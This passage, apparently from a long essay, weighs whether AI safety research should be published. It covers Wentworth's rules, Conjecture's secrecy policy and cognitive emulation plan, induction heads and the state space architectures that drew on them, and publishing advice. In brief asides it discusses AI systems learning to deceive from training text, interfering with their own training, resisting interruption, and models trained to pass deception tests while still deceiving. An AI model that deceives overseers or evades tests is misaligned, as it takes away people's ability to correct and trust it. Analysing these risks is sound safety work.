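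He did accept part of the objection. His work is most likely to matter for capabilities in the worlds where it is useful for alignment at all, so if he ever regrets publishing something, it will probably be in a world where he might otherwise have succeeded. Most theories turn out to be useless, which makes publication look harmless on average, but that is less reassuring for a researcher who is betting that their own theory is an exception.

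Wentworth also rejected the idea that alignment researchers would eventually have to influence governments or AI companies. He argued that solving alignment requires such a detailed understanding of intelligence that any team able to do it could easily build AGI. If so, the team doesn't need an outside company to adopt its plan, and obscurity does much less harm than the other theorist feared. The commenter replied that such a team would still need money and staff, and that a demonstration to attract them would lead people to look up the earlier publications. Wentworth answered that money can replace attention, and that funders could probably already provide hundreds of millions of dollars for something worthwhile.

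The commenter also worried that once people learned a small group intended to build AGI on its own and use it to change the world, the public, rival companies and governments would all have reasons to stop it. The group would therefore have to conceal its purpose as well as its research, but the commenter thought it was too late for that because prominent people in the field had already discussed such plans in public. Wentworth's rules about obscure theory don't cover that kind of secret, which is easy to understand and can spread without a demonstration.

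### AI systems that read everything

The model assumes that readers have little time. One commenter, who usually followed the same model, pointed out that it fails for an AI system trained on the public internet, which has time to read everything a researcher writes. The commenter thought it was usually good to include alignment research in training data, because it could make AI systems better at alignment research relative to capabilities research. But it could also help them understand how to deceive people. Someone else noted that the benefit applies only to models that people use for alignment work.

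Another participant thought the choice of training text would have very little effect. They argued that an AI capable of taking over the world could come up with the relevant ideas itself, and that a small amount of text would not change its motives if it strongly wanted to take over. One reader largely agreed but thought the text might matter at an intermediate stage, when a system could think about its own values and interfere with its training but was not yet clever enough to foresee its mistakes. Such a system might misunderstand its values and lock in the misunderstanding, and alignment writing could affect how it handled that stage.

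Removing a subject from training data is also difficult. A filter might catch 99% or 99.9% of alignment discussions and miss the rest, because some are indirect or allegorical. A researcher who wants to keep an idea from future AI systems therefore can't count on deleting it later and has to decide before publishing.

The argument that training text has little influence concerns what an AI might want or work out for itself. It doesn't address whether published ideas would help people build dangerous AI sooner. One participant asked whether particular texts in the training data could make dangerous language models arrive some months earlier. Published ideas could also speed up dangerous AI if people used AI to search for neglected ones. The commenter who had considered total secrecy imagined an adversary with AI assistance going through a researcher's old blog posts. Such an adversary would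 not need the research to be popular, and could examine theorists who were not worth a human spy's time. If AI could also do the months of work needed to turn a theory into a working program, it would weaken both of the protections Wentworth described. Because posts stay online, a researcher who publishes today has to consider the tools readers will have in five years.

### Comparing alignment with capabilities

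Some researchers would decide what to publish by comparing how much a piece of work helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities. Wentworth endorsed a simple version of this, writing that most research is obviously more relevant to one than the other and that it isn't productive to look for remote ways it might serve both. His advice is sensible when the answer is clear, but it seldom is for the design of an AGI that stays safe as it learns.

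A commenter mentioned a more permissive rule, under which research is good if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is higher than the average for all current research. That average includes work such as hardware design that does nothing for alignment, so almost any research that contributes something to alignment would pass. The commenter was not sure the rule was good, and the discussion led to a simple model for examining it.

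In the model, AGI arrives when the world has accumulated *C* units of capabilities research, and it is aligned if alignment research has reached *A* units by then. The world produces *r* units of alignment research for each unit of capabilities research. One more paper adds *a* units of alignment research and *c* units of capabilities research.

Without the paper, the world has *rC* units of alignment when AGI arrives. With it, the rest of the world has to produce only *C* − *c* units of capabilities before AGI arrives, so the total is:

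*a* + *r*(*C* − *c*) = *rC* + (*a* − *rc*)

The paper adds *a*, but the world loses *rc*, the alignment research that others would have done if AGI had arrived later. The paper increases the total amount of alignment research only if *a*/*c* is greater than *r*.

Suppose that *C* is 100 and *A* is 50, and that *r* is 0.49. Without the paper, alignment reaches 49 units and the outcome is failure by one unit. A paper with *a* = 3 and *c* = 4 raises the total to 3 + 0.49 × 96 = 50.04, which turns failure into success. A paper with *a* = 1 and *c* = 4 lowers it to 48.04, so it makes matters worse even though it contains some real alignment research. The results for other values of *r* show when each paper changes the outcome:

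| World's rate *r* | No paper | Paper with *a* = 3, *c* = 4 | Paper with *a* = 1, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 (failure) | 41.4 (failure) | 39.4 (failure) |
| 0.49 | 49 (failure) | 50.04 (success) | 48.04 (failure) |
| 0.505 | 50.5 (success) | 51.48 (success) | 49.48 (failure) |
| 0.60 | 60 (success) | 60.6 (success) | 58.6 (success) |

Neither paper matters when *r* is 0.40 or 0.60, because the world misses or passes the requirement by too much. A single paper can decide the outcome only if *rC* is close to *A*, which means that *r* is close to *A*/*C*, or 0.5 here. In those worlds, requiring a paper's ratio to exceed *r* is roughly the same as requiring it to exceed *A*/*C*, which is also the threshold the exact calculation gives. The first paper, whose ratio is 0.75, makes the world meet the requirement if *r* is between about 0.490 and 0.5, and the second, whose ratio is 0.25,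 makes it miss the requirement if *r* is between 0.5 and about 0.510.

A paper therefore has to do more than beat the current average. If *r* were 0.2, the second paper would beat the average and raise alignment from 20 units to 20.2, far short of the 50 required. The paper would change the outcome only if the average were much higher than its author believed, and then it would do harm. This reasoning assumes that the author knows the requirement *A*/*C* but is unsure of *r*. An author who knew *r* but was unsure of the requirement should compare the paper with *r* instead, because the paper could matter only if the requirement were close to *r*.

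Another participant proposed asking whether a paper solves a larger fraction of the remaining alignment problem than of the remaining capabilities problem. This is the same test, since *a*/*A* exceeds *c*/*C* exactly when *a*/*c* exceeds *A*/*C*. A researcher may find it easier to compare these fractions than to guess at units of research.

Wentworth did not consider a better ratio a sufficient test, because everyone might still die. In the world where *r* is 0.40, the first paper clearly passes the ratio test, yet AGI still arrives unaligned. Reaching 50 units would take eight such papers. He suspected that a better version of the test existed but did not know what it was.

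The model also leaves out any benefit of delay other than more alignment research at the usual rate. Someone who thinks humanity will survive only through an unlikely rescue from outside would want to delay all research as long as possible, to allow more time for it. The same person might publish work that does little for alignment but persuades governments to take AI seriously.

A more basic problem is that the model treats research as interchangeable units that add up, an assumption the participants recognised as doubtful. It fails for plans that depend on a particular architecture. The three units of alignment in the first paper might consist entirely of a check on how an AGI replays its memories. If the first AGI has no replay step, those units contribute nothing to aligning it, while the paper's four units of capabilities may still have helped someone build it. The paper that saved the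 world at *r* = 0.49 would then leave it with 47.04 units of alignment instead of 49.

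## Conjecture's secrecy policy and its outline of cognitive emulation

Wentworth's rules help one researcher decide what to post. A company also has to decide what each employee may know. Conjecture, an AI safety company that Connor Leahy and others started in London in early 2022, published its policy on this in July of that year. Seven months later it announced cognitive emulation, a safety plan that depends on a particular AGI design, and withheld most of the technical details.

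Conjecture published the policy partly so that outsiders could shame it if it broke the rules. It also hoped that other organisations would adopt similar policies, since organisations can speak more freely when each knows what the other will keep private.

### Deciding who may know

Conjecture planned to keep secrets from most of its own staff, however much it trusted them, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. If only five people are told, at 95% each, the chance is about 77%.

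The rules cover only information that would directly advance AGI capabilities, not information that would merely embarrass the company. Obvious examples are code, techniques and theories that make neural networks train faster. Staff also may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a published technique for faster training. Revealing this would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because outsiders would learn which of many public ideas a serious laboratory has picked.

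Staff assign whole projects, rather than individual ideas, to one of three levels of secrecy. This hides some harmless ideas along with the dangerous ones, but people find it easier to keep track of one secret than many.

| Level | Who may know | What a move to the next, more open level requires |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
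| Private | Chosen groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

Leahy was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Three colleagues were to succeed him in a fixed order. When someone started a project, he and the project leader discussed what it covered, what already existed in writing, who knew about it and who should know, and then chose a secrecy level. Any employee could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. New work that could conceivably advance capabilities started as secret by default.

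Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts its members have agreed to share more widely. To add a person to a secret project, a member consults the project leader and gives the others a chance to object. The coordinator settles any dispute.

The policy makes opening a project up much harder than closing it, but it discourages staff from making public work secret again, since the work's disappearance might attract attention and other people may have kept copies. Conjecture was still recruiting its trusted outsiders when it published the policy, and the candidates included Yudkowsky, Wentworth and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.

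These rules reverse the unilateralist's curse, because at Conjecture the most cautious person decides. By the same arithmetic as before, five members who each have a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless release would block it about 67% of the time. That is sensible if a leak is far worse than a delay, as Conjecture believed. The rules suit a safety plan less well, because other developers may need to hear about the plan in time to use it. Conjecture itself wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food", and such ideas are useful only if people share them.

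### Accidents and spies

Under the policy, Conjecture immediately fires any employee who deliberately leaks a secret, including a senior leader. The coordinator judges whether a leak was deliberate and has to be open about the verdict with everyone who knows the secret. If Leahy is the suspect, Gabriel Alfour, who is next in the succession, judges the case, possibly with outside reviewers.

Someone who leaks by mistake should tell the project leader and the coordinator as soon as possible, before going back to the people who heard, because a hasty request for silence could show them that they had heard something valuable. Conjecture promised not to fire people who raised concerns in good faith, except after a particularly egregious leak. This is sensible because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes.

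The policy aims to prevent accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to later policies. Under the policy, staff should share secrets by speaking rather than writing, remember that Google Docs keeps deleted text in its version history, and avoid bragging to romantic partners.

Conjecture's employees could tell each other that they were working on something secret, which MIRI's rule, as Jessica Taylor remembered it, was meant to prevent. If an outsider asked directly, they were supposed to admit that they followed a secrecy policy and explain why. But they were also advised to usually talk about other work and avoid implying that they had anything to hide. An employee can do both, but an outsider who only hears them smoothly change the subject can't tell whether they are keeping a secret or have no results.

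Conjecture expected secrecy to be hard on its staff, who were mostly young immigrants with few friends outside work. It warned that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak. It considered giving everyone some work they could talk about, or letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret project, but it didn't guarantee either.

### A plan built from human-like parts

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* appeared in February 2023 after a review under the secrecy policy. The company no longer hoped to go straight to an AGI with the right goals and instead wanted to build systems whose abilities people could predict and limit, which it thought would be far easier. People could then use those systems to speed up work on the full alignment problem.

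Conjecture objected to developers adding capabilities through what it called "Magic", computation that works without anyone knowing why. A cognitive emulation, or CoEm, would contain as little Magic as possible, and its builders would track where it was. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to label any code that bypasses the usual memory protections, so that reviewers know where to look. The parts of a CoEm could be neural networks or ordinary code, as long as each did what a human thinker would logically do, without unrecorded side effects.

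Conjecture wanted cognitive emulation to reproduce the steps of thought rather than the neurons, so that people could inspect the result itself. Someone might trust a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain because they trusted the person and the copying process, but the copy would still be a black box.

Conjecture wanted the parts to be human-like because people have long experience of what humans can and can't do, and laws and institutions depend on those limits. As a test, it proposed that someone should be able to replace the humans in any arrangement with CoEms without drastically changing how the arrangement works. It also expected CoEms to accept new tasks as employees do, and thought developers could leave out most human emotions and desires. Conjecture did not claim to prevent misuse by a malicious or careless user.

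The post describes a finished system in some detail, but it doesn't explain which steps of human thought Conjecture would reproduce first, how it would build any of them, how it would measure Magic, or why a system made of limited parts would stay limited.

### Withheld, unfinished or both

Conjecture said in 2023 that it was leaving out the technical details and would not share much "for now" because most other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. A reader could easily have assumed that the details existed.

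A year later, in *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) described how the plan had developed. The first rough ideas dated from late summer 2022, and in early 2023 there were still "many unanswered technical questions". The company needed another year of work before it was certain of the direction. The outline therefore lacked some details because Conjecture considered them hazardous and others because it had not yet worked them out. Leahy did not say how much was missing for each reason.

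The 2023 post also claims no original ideas. It credits similar ones to Ought, MIRI, Christiano, Wentworth and the researcher Chris Olah, and presents Conjecture's contribution as taking existing ideas seriously and combining them. Under Conjecture's policy, the choice of which published techniques to use can itself be a hazard, so a plan made entirely of public parts could still qualify as secret. This position is consistent but hard to test, because finding every part in the literature does not show that the combination was harmless.

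By the end of 2024 there were more reasons for the gaps. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) sets out five phases of work, with cognitive emulation last. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had a lot to say about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, but that it would "have to wait for another day", and they gave no reason for the delay.

Leahy and Alfour said that Conjecture couldn't afford to build another part of the roadmap, an "empty language model" that would first learn patterns of reasoning without facts. Developers could then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. Leahy and Alfour also mentioned internal debugging tools that weren't ready for release. Commercial secrecy may have played a part as well, since Conjecture was already working with its first enterprise customers, although Leahy did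 not give that as a reason.

### What readers could criticise

Of the three levels of detail (goal, component and mechanism), the 2023 post states the goal, which readers discussed at length, describes the component only loosely, as human-like building blocks, and omits the mechanism.

Conjecture claimed that people know a lot about building safe and beneficial systems out of humans. The researcher Wei Dai answered that the world is in trouble largely because people lack this knowledge, and gave the example of companies racing to build AI. Another reader pointed out that food and medicine have at least become safer since Victorian times.

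A chess player of moderate skill objected to the idea of a machine that is good at chess for human reasons. He looks only a few moves ahead, and most of his skill is an intuition about good positions that he can't explain or teach. He saw the same combination of opaque judgement and simple search in AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. If he is right, a faithful copy of human chess would contain a lot of Magic. Conjecture had conceded in a footnote that human intuition is largely Magic at present, which makes it hard to see how a system could be both very human-like and easy to inspect. The plan depends on people understanding human thought much better than they do now.

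Many readers doubted the plan could succeed in time. Conjecture accepted that its route to AGI was slower, and compared a CoEm to Deep Blue, the chess computer that took a lot of handcrafted work and was far weaker than AlphaZero. One reader said the project should have started seven years earlier. Another replied that a rival had joined the race to sequence the human genome nearly seven years late, with different technology, and finished at about the same time.

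None of these criticisms requires access to anything secret, but readers had little information for judging whether the method would succeed. Garrett Baker asked for a concrete line of research. One reader called the post a list of desirable properties with the "how" missing. Another thought it sounded "like a wish". This reader wouldn't have objected to a secret method but couldn't tell whether Conjecture had one.

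A reader who compared the plan with other designs made of many parts pointed out that dividing an AI into parts does not automatically make it easier to understand or correct. A designer has to show that a specific architecture has those properties. Suppose one part of a CoEm writes programs and another runs them. Each might do only what a human programmer could, but if the first can write a program that improves the second, the pair's abilities may have no fixed limit. Anyone can raise this as a general worry, but a critic would have to know what the parts can pass to each other to find out whether Conjecture's design has the flaw.

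Leahy and Alfour's roadmap gives an example of the criticism that such detail makes possible. It discusses Voyager, a system in which the language model GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them in later programs. Leahy and Alfour could read the programs from a Voyager run. They found that the early ones, such as those for crafting a chest or mining coal, were sensible, but later ones were clumsy, such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal ore. They concluded that a system of readable parts can still become unmanageable as it grows. Outsiders had no CoEm to examine in this way.

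Leahy's 2024 account made the bolder claim that a CoEm told to do ten simple tasks in order would complete them all every time. If each task succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time, and a chain of a hundred succeeds only about 37% of the time. The parts therefore have to be nearly perfect. Leahy said that they were but gave no test results, and outsiders could not check the claim.

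### Questions that Conjecture left open

*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, March 2023) lists questions that came out of several hours of discussion with a colleague. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees thought the proposal's section on minimising Magic was probably the most important, but complained that it explained very little. They also asked how understanding a system today would show what it could do later. For example, someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could assess the child's current abilities without knowing what the same brain could do at thirty.

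They accepted that some answers might be hazardous but hoped to get the rest. Leahy thanked them and said that Conjecture planned to publish a follow-up within a couple of weeks. Mikhail Samin later asked whether it still planned to, and the thread contains no reply.

Fear of speeding up AI development can't explain all of Conjecture's silence. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees also asked whether the plan could compete with ordinary AI, whether it would work only if governments banned Magic, and what share of Conjecture's alignment researchers would work on it. Answering these questions would not have taught anyone how to train a network faster.

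Readers can't tell from an outline like this whether the plan has a working mechanism, because a company with only a sincere hope could publish the same text as one with a good secret method. As Conjecture's policy suggested, outside reviewers could have partly remedied this by reading the hidden details and vouching that they existed. Conjecture thanked outside reviewers of the 2023 post but didn't report what they had read or whether they found it convincing. It could also have deposited a dated, sealed description to be opened later, which would have shown what the company knew in 2023 but not whether the method worked.

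Secrecy would also have caused problems if the plan had succeeded. Kristian Freed argued in *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (2023) that Conjecture would have to keep a finished CoEm locked away for it to count as safe, so outsiders would have to take its safety on trust, much as they do with black-box models. He added that others would probably reproduce a model with a new architecture once they knew it existed, perhaps without the safety features. If so, secrecy would protect the mechanism only until someone announced that it worked.

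The outline also made Conjecture less useful to other researchers. One reader of the 2023 post sharply lowered their estimate of the company's value, because a small organisation mostly contributes parts that others can add to their own systems. Conjecture's earlier work on looking inside neural networks was such a part, but cognitive emulation would matter only if the company succeeded spectacularly. Another reader liked the outline because it was so different from other proposals, since nobody knew how to solve alignment and researchers tend to neglect plans that will probably achieve nothing but might achieve a great deal.

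### The argument over the 2024 roadmap

When the roadmap appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader complained that its alignment section seemed to be missing. The reader asked Leahy to name tools or theory he hoped to develop, even speculative ones, and to explain how they would help with particular problems. These problems included whether a system's goals would survive a change in its understanding of the world, and whether people could still interrupt a system that had reasons to resist.

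Leahy answered that the hope was more to make these problems irrelevant than to solve them. Developers who can't be sure how a system will behave can instead build one they are sure of, then improve it step by step without unexpectedly reaching dangerous capabilities. He also expected the problems to disappear as understanding improved. In his view, people describe an AI as an agent with goals because they don't understand how it works, much as someone who doesn't know cell biology has to use psychology to predict what a person will do.

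The reader wasn't persuaded. Some high-level theories, like the four humours, are so confused that scientists do better to discard them, but others, like Newton's physics, remain useful after scientists learn the finer detail. The reader thought that describing an AI by its goals was more like Newton's physics, and worried that Conjecture could spend years making easy systems legible without making progress on the powerful ones that matter.

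They also disagreed about what would happen when legibility and capability conflicted. Leahy said that anyone who gave up legibility would no longer be following the plan, and that this was a problem for governments to solve. The reader thought relying on governments was a large gamble, because the boundary is fuzzy and companies have huge incentives to cross it. Conjecture's secrecy makes the gamble larger, because officials can hardly require a safer method that its inventors won't describe.

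Leahy rejected the question's assumptions and said he was not close to having solved all of these problems. He did not claim in this exchange that the tools were secret. On empty language models, the reader suggested that the real obstacle was theoretical understanding, and Leahy answered directly that it was computing power and staff. The reader replied that a doctoral student with two graphics processors might make progress, and suggested that the problem might suit a prize.

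### What Conjecture built

Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription product. It later released its first public tools for the roadmap, Tactics and CTAC. Tactics is a platform where developers can write short programs that call a language model and put those programs online. CTAC, a language for such programs, is partly a programming language and partly a way of writing prompts. Leahy and Alfour called CTAC an early proof of concept.

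They were more specific about these tools than Conjecture had been about cognitive emulation in 2023. They described how people could review a program before it runs, pause it while it runs and read a record of its steps afterwards. They also listed commands they might add, including one that would let a system examine its recent steps and write down its thoughts about them. These proposals are detailed enough for critics to assess and for developers of language model agents to copy.

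The later phases remained private or unfinished. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress on teaching a model selected facts and predicting what it would infer from them. They thought they knew how to complete that research but did not expect it to appear in public products soon.

In April 2025 the newest articles on Conjecture's website were two tutorials from December 2024, which showed how to build simple games with Tactics. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* web page was still online in August 2026. It recommends training models for specific, predictable tasks, building AI from components, using language models sparingly and automating real workflows before attempting harder ones. The page identifies the components more clearly than the 2023 post did, but does not explain how Conjecture would keep a system within human limits as its developers combine more of them.

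## Published safety research that improved AI systems: induction heads and human feedback

MIRI, Wentworth and Conjecture feared that safety research would help people build more capable AI, but they were mostly guessing about ideas nobody had used yet. Two lines of published research provide better evidence. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism inside language models called an induction head, and within a year academics had designed new kinds of model with it in mind. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI began developing methods for learning from human feedback, which the company later used in training ChatGPT.

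### What an induction head does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most leading models use the Transformer architecture, whose central component is attention. Each attention head compares the current token with every earlier one and copies information from those that match best.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If A was followed by B earlier, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Suppose a story introduces "Anna Petrov" and later reaches "Anna" again, and each name is one token. A head in an earlier layer has stored with each token a record of the token before it, so "Petrov" carries the information that it followed "Anna". At the second "Anna", the induction head uses that record to attend to "Petrov" and raises its probability. This works even for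 names that never appeared in training, because the rule is the same whatever A and B are.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This ability lets a user get a model to do a task by putting a few examples in the prompt, without retraining the model. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th.

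"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 Transformers through training and found that induction heads form in a short period early on, when most of the in-context learning ability also appears. Changing the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time changed when the ability appeared to match. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the paper called its overall case preliminary and indirect.

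The researchers who studied induction heads did so for the sake of safety. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, might let people deal with safety problems systematically and anticipate new ones. In-context learning interested the researchers partly because it makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to predict. But someone designing a rival architecture can also use an explanation of how Transformers learn from context to see what the new architecture must be able to do.

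### Two architectures built around induction tasks

Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary and updating it as each token arrives. In 2022 they were worse than Transformers at language, perhaps because of their design or because companies had put far more effort into Transformers.

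Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated the gap in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, about nine months after Anthropic's paper appeared. They tested small models on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues for the claim that such tasks capture most in-context learning. In the induction head task, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier. In associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and had to answer "2" when "a" appeared again. Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that, unlike attention, these designs could not remember a token that follows a particular event or compare tokens across a sequence.

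They built a layer called H3 to supply both. One part holds the last few tokens and can detect whether the previous one was the key "a". If it was, a multiplication lets the current value through to another part, which stores it for the rest of the sequence. A second multiplication releases the stored value when "a" appears again. Together, these parts do the job of the two heads in an induction circuit.

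The task scores in the table are percentages correct for two-layer models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary web text, so lower is better. The perplexity figures come from larger models with about 125 million parameters.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
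| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

Without attention, H3 trailed the Transformer by only 0.4 points, while Gated State Spaces trailed it by 3.4, so the diagnosis from the induction tasks was useful. It mattered less for the hybrid models. With two attention layers, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid and also beat the Transformer, although on its own it had scored barely above chance on the induction task. At this model size, a developer willing to keep two attention layers could have got most of the benefit without a layer designed for induction.

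Fu and colleagues also reported that their hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster than Transformers. At up to 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrids matched or beat Transformers of the same size on most tasks in a standard language benchmark. Some of the improvement in training speed came from a better way to run the calculations on graphics processors, which was unrelated to interpretability.

Three of the same researchers helped design Hyena, which generalises H3. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) called induction and recall "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" and made them harder with larger vocabularies and longer sequences. They used such tasks to identify three properties of attention worth copying: its calculation depends on the input, it can connect tokens however far apart they are, and it does not need more parameters for longer texts. Hyena gets these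 properties by alternating long convolutions, which are weighted sums over earlier tokens, with multiplications by values computed from the input.

Hyena matched a Transformer with 335 million parameters while using 20% less computation in training. It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on about 64,000. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a LessWrong post about the two designs, quotes the Hyena paper's acknowledgement that the work "would not have been possible without" several things, including research by Olsson and colleagues. The experiments also show this influence, so the evidence isn't limited to an acknowledgement, where people tend to be generous.

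### What became of the designs

The LessWrong post predicted that neither H3 nor Hyena would do much to bring AGI closer. That looks right, since Transformers remained the industry standard and, in later experiments, succeeded at associative recall where H3 and Hyena failed. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied to the post that he knew of no lasting capability gain from interpretability. He added that extra structure built into networks usually stops helping as the networks grow, with a few exceptions, such as the layers that keep a network's internal values in a steady range.

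Mamba, a later state space model, trained as efficiently as modern Transformers and needed much less compute to run. When Chan read the Mamba paper in March 2024, he called this line of work the best argument that interpretability had concrete effects on capabilities. He and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had previously reassured people that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the most capable models. He now found that argument "substantially weaker". He still doubted that interpretability had contributed much, because researchers had tested models on toy tasks before anyone described induction heads, and Mamba's designers had not used Anthropic's measure of induction.

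The short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, has a clearer history. *Mamba-3 Part 1* (2026), a post introducing the latest Mamba model, traces it to H3, whose designers took the idea from Anthropic's safety research on "smeared" induction heads. In its experiment on cause and effect, Anthropic had altered the architecture to blend information from each token into the next so that induction heads could form more easily. In the original Mamba, the short convolution, rather than the state space layer, performs the induction. Mamba made the short convolution popular, and most of the best models of this family came to include it.

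Mamba-3 drops the short convolution. Its designers found that adding it back slightly worsened performance, and they suspect that the model's new core already does similar work. They expect developers to use Mamba-3 layers mostly alongside attention, and by 2026 developers had built large hybrid models that match pure Transformers with less computation. In the designers' own tests, a Mamba-3 model with 1.5 billion parameters took about 141 seconds to read and generate sequences of 16,384 tokens, while a Transformer took about 977. On sequences of 512 tokens, the two took almost the same time.

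Most of that saving comes from the fixed-size summary, which state space models had before Anthropic published anything about induction heads. If Anthropic had kept its paper private, Fu and colleagues would still have had an associative recall task, for which they cited a separate source. *Mamba-3 Part 1* also lists RWKV-4 as another early design that used a short convolution, and does not credit interpretability for it. This suggests others could have rederived the component, but does not show how much later they would have combined it with a good state space model. Outsiders also cannot measure what the leading companies gained, because those companies disclose little about their architectures.

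The other recent evidence is an essay on Stanford University's website, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. Its examples include work on attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. The essay defines interpretability broadly, counting informal analysis that relies on intuition and trial and error. This is good evidence that understanding networks helps people improve them, but weaker evidence about the effect of safety publications, since people who only wanted better models had strong reasons to study attention themselves.

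### Hobbhahn and Chan's advice on publishing

H3 also started an argument about publication. People on Twitter worried that interpretability had led to a capability advance. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) then tried to work out what researchers should do.

They knew of no case in which an attempt to make a network more interpretable had directly made it more capable. H3 and Hyena were less direct cases, in which other researchers confirmed that an interpretability finding had influenced their designs. Interpretability tools could also speed up ordinary development, because a developer could check whether a network has learned a concept without waiting to see it in the network's behaviour.

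Hobbhahn and Chan did not find the short list of harms very reassuring. They thought a tool's potential to advance capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, so interpretability may have done little harm because it was not yet very useful. They also identified a harm that involves no capability gain. If researchers publish their best tests for deception, companies may train models against those tests and produce models that pass them but deceive people in other ways.

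They also listed four benefits of publishing: others can build on the work and so help the researchers, researchers get feedback, newcomers gain the credentials they need, and academics may join the field. They considered publication clearly good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment, a test close to the ratio that Wentworth's readers had debated.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case whether to publish and to whom. A private document for trusted readers reaches the fewest people, followed by a LessWrong post, a public preprint and a conference paper. They advised sharing foundational insights into how networks work with a small audience first. Methods for detecting what a network represents seemed less risky to them, and the discovery of one more circuit seemed to carry almost no risk. They also warned that a few publications will account for most of the good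 and harm, so safely publishing five minor results is little evidence that a major one is safe.

It is unclear how this advice would have applied to the induction heads paper in early 2022. Its description of a circuit seems harmless to publish, but it also offered a general explanation of in-context learning, which seems foundational. Researchers designing state space models were best able to see its use for a new architecture, but a safety researcher would have had little reason to choose them as trusted readers. Private circulation would probably have kept the paper from them, though safety researchers might never have known what they had prevented. They would also have lost the newcomers whom the paper brought into interpretability.

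Several researchers gave Hobbhahn and Chan their opinions. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them less capable. He thought that research too dangerous to publish was often better left undone, and Nanda largely agreed. Nanda cared more about building a field that valued understanding over higher scores, and firmly opposed secrecy that left people paralysed.

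A contributor called Lucius thought alignment required much deeper understanding than anyone had, perhaps enough to write a language model as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He expected that understanding to produce massive capability gains, and wanted confidentiality agreements in place before anyone reached it. Soares favoured a large interpretability community whose members shared everything with each other, kept their results from the outside world and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

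One reader replied that publishing was bound to help interpretability relatively more, because so few people worked on it and so many worked on capabilities. A participant in the later discussion of H3 argued the opposite, that capabilities researchers will make more use of whatever anyone publishes because there are more of them and their problem is easier. Someone else replied that an easy problem may have many solutions, in which case one more adds little, while a single workable idea could help enormously with a problem that has almost none.

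These arguments can't settle the question without a record of who used which research. The pessimist about publishing had tried to provide one, but could name only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, activation addition, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Another participant added a similar technique that had grown out of research on a model trained to play the board game Othello. The pessimist thought more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities. But most papers have little influence, so the count is weak evidence, and nobody had shown that either group of papers had lasting effects.

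James Payor admired Anthropic's research on Transformer circuits and was glad to have read it, but he expected that publishing it had been quite harmful. Nanda hoped that such work would attract talented people to interpretability. Payor answered that it had also attracted the designers of Hyena, and that invitation-only workshops could recruit people with less risk. A mathematics academic in the same discussion argued that academics and students will publish something anyway, and that colleagues who did not switch to interpretability would keep publishing capabilities research. On that view, even an interpretability paper with some capability value may be an improvement, provided that its author would otherwise have written a worse one.

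### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Casper also pointed out that alignment work other than interpretability raised these questions, and that one such technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was already changing the world. In RLHF, a model produces several answers and people choose the ones they prefer. A second network learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like, and developers then train the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. RLHF works with many architectures, so it is relevant to the fear that publishing alignment work will speed up AI development, but not to the special difficulties of a plan that depends on a particular design.

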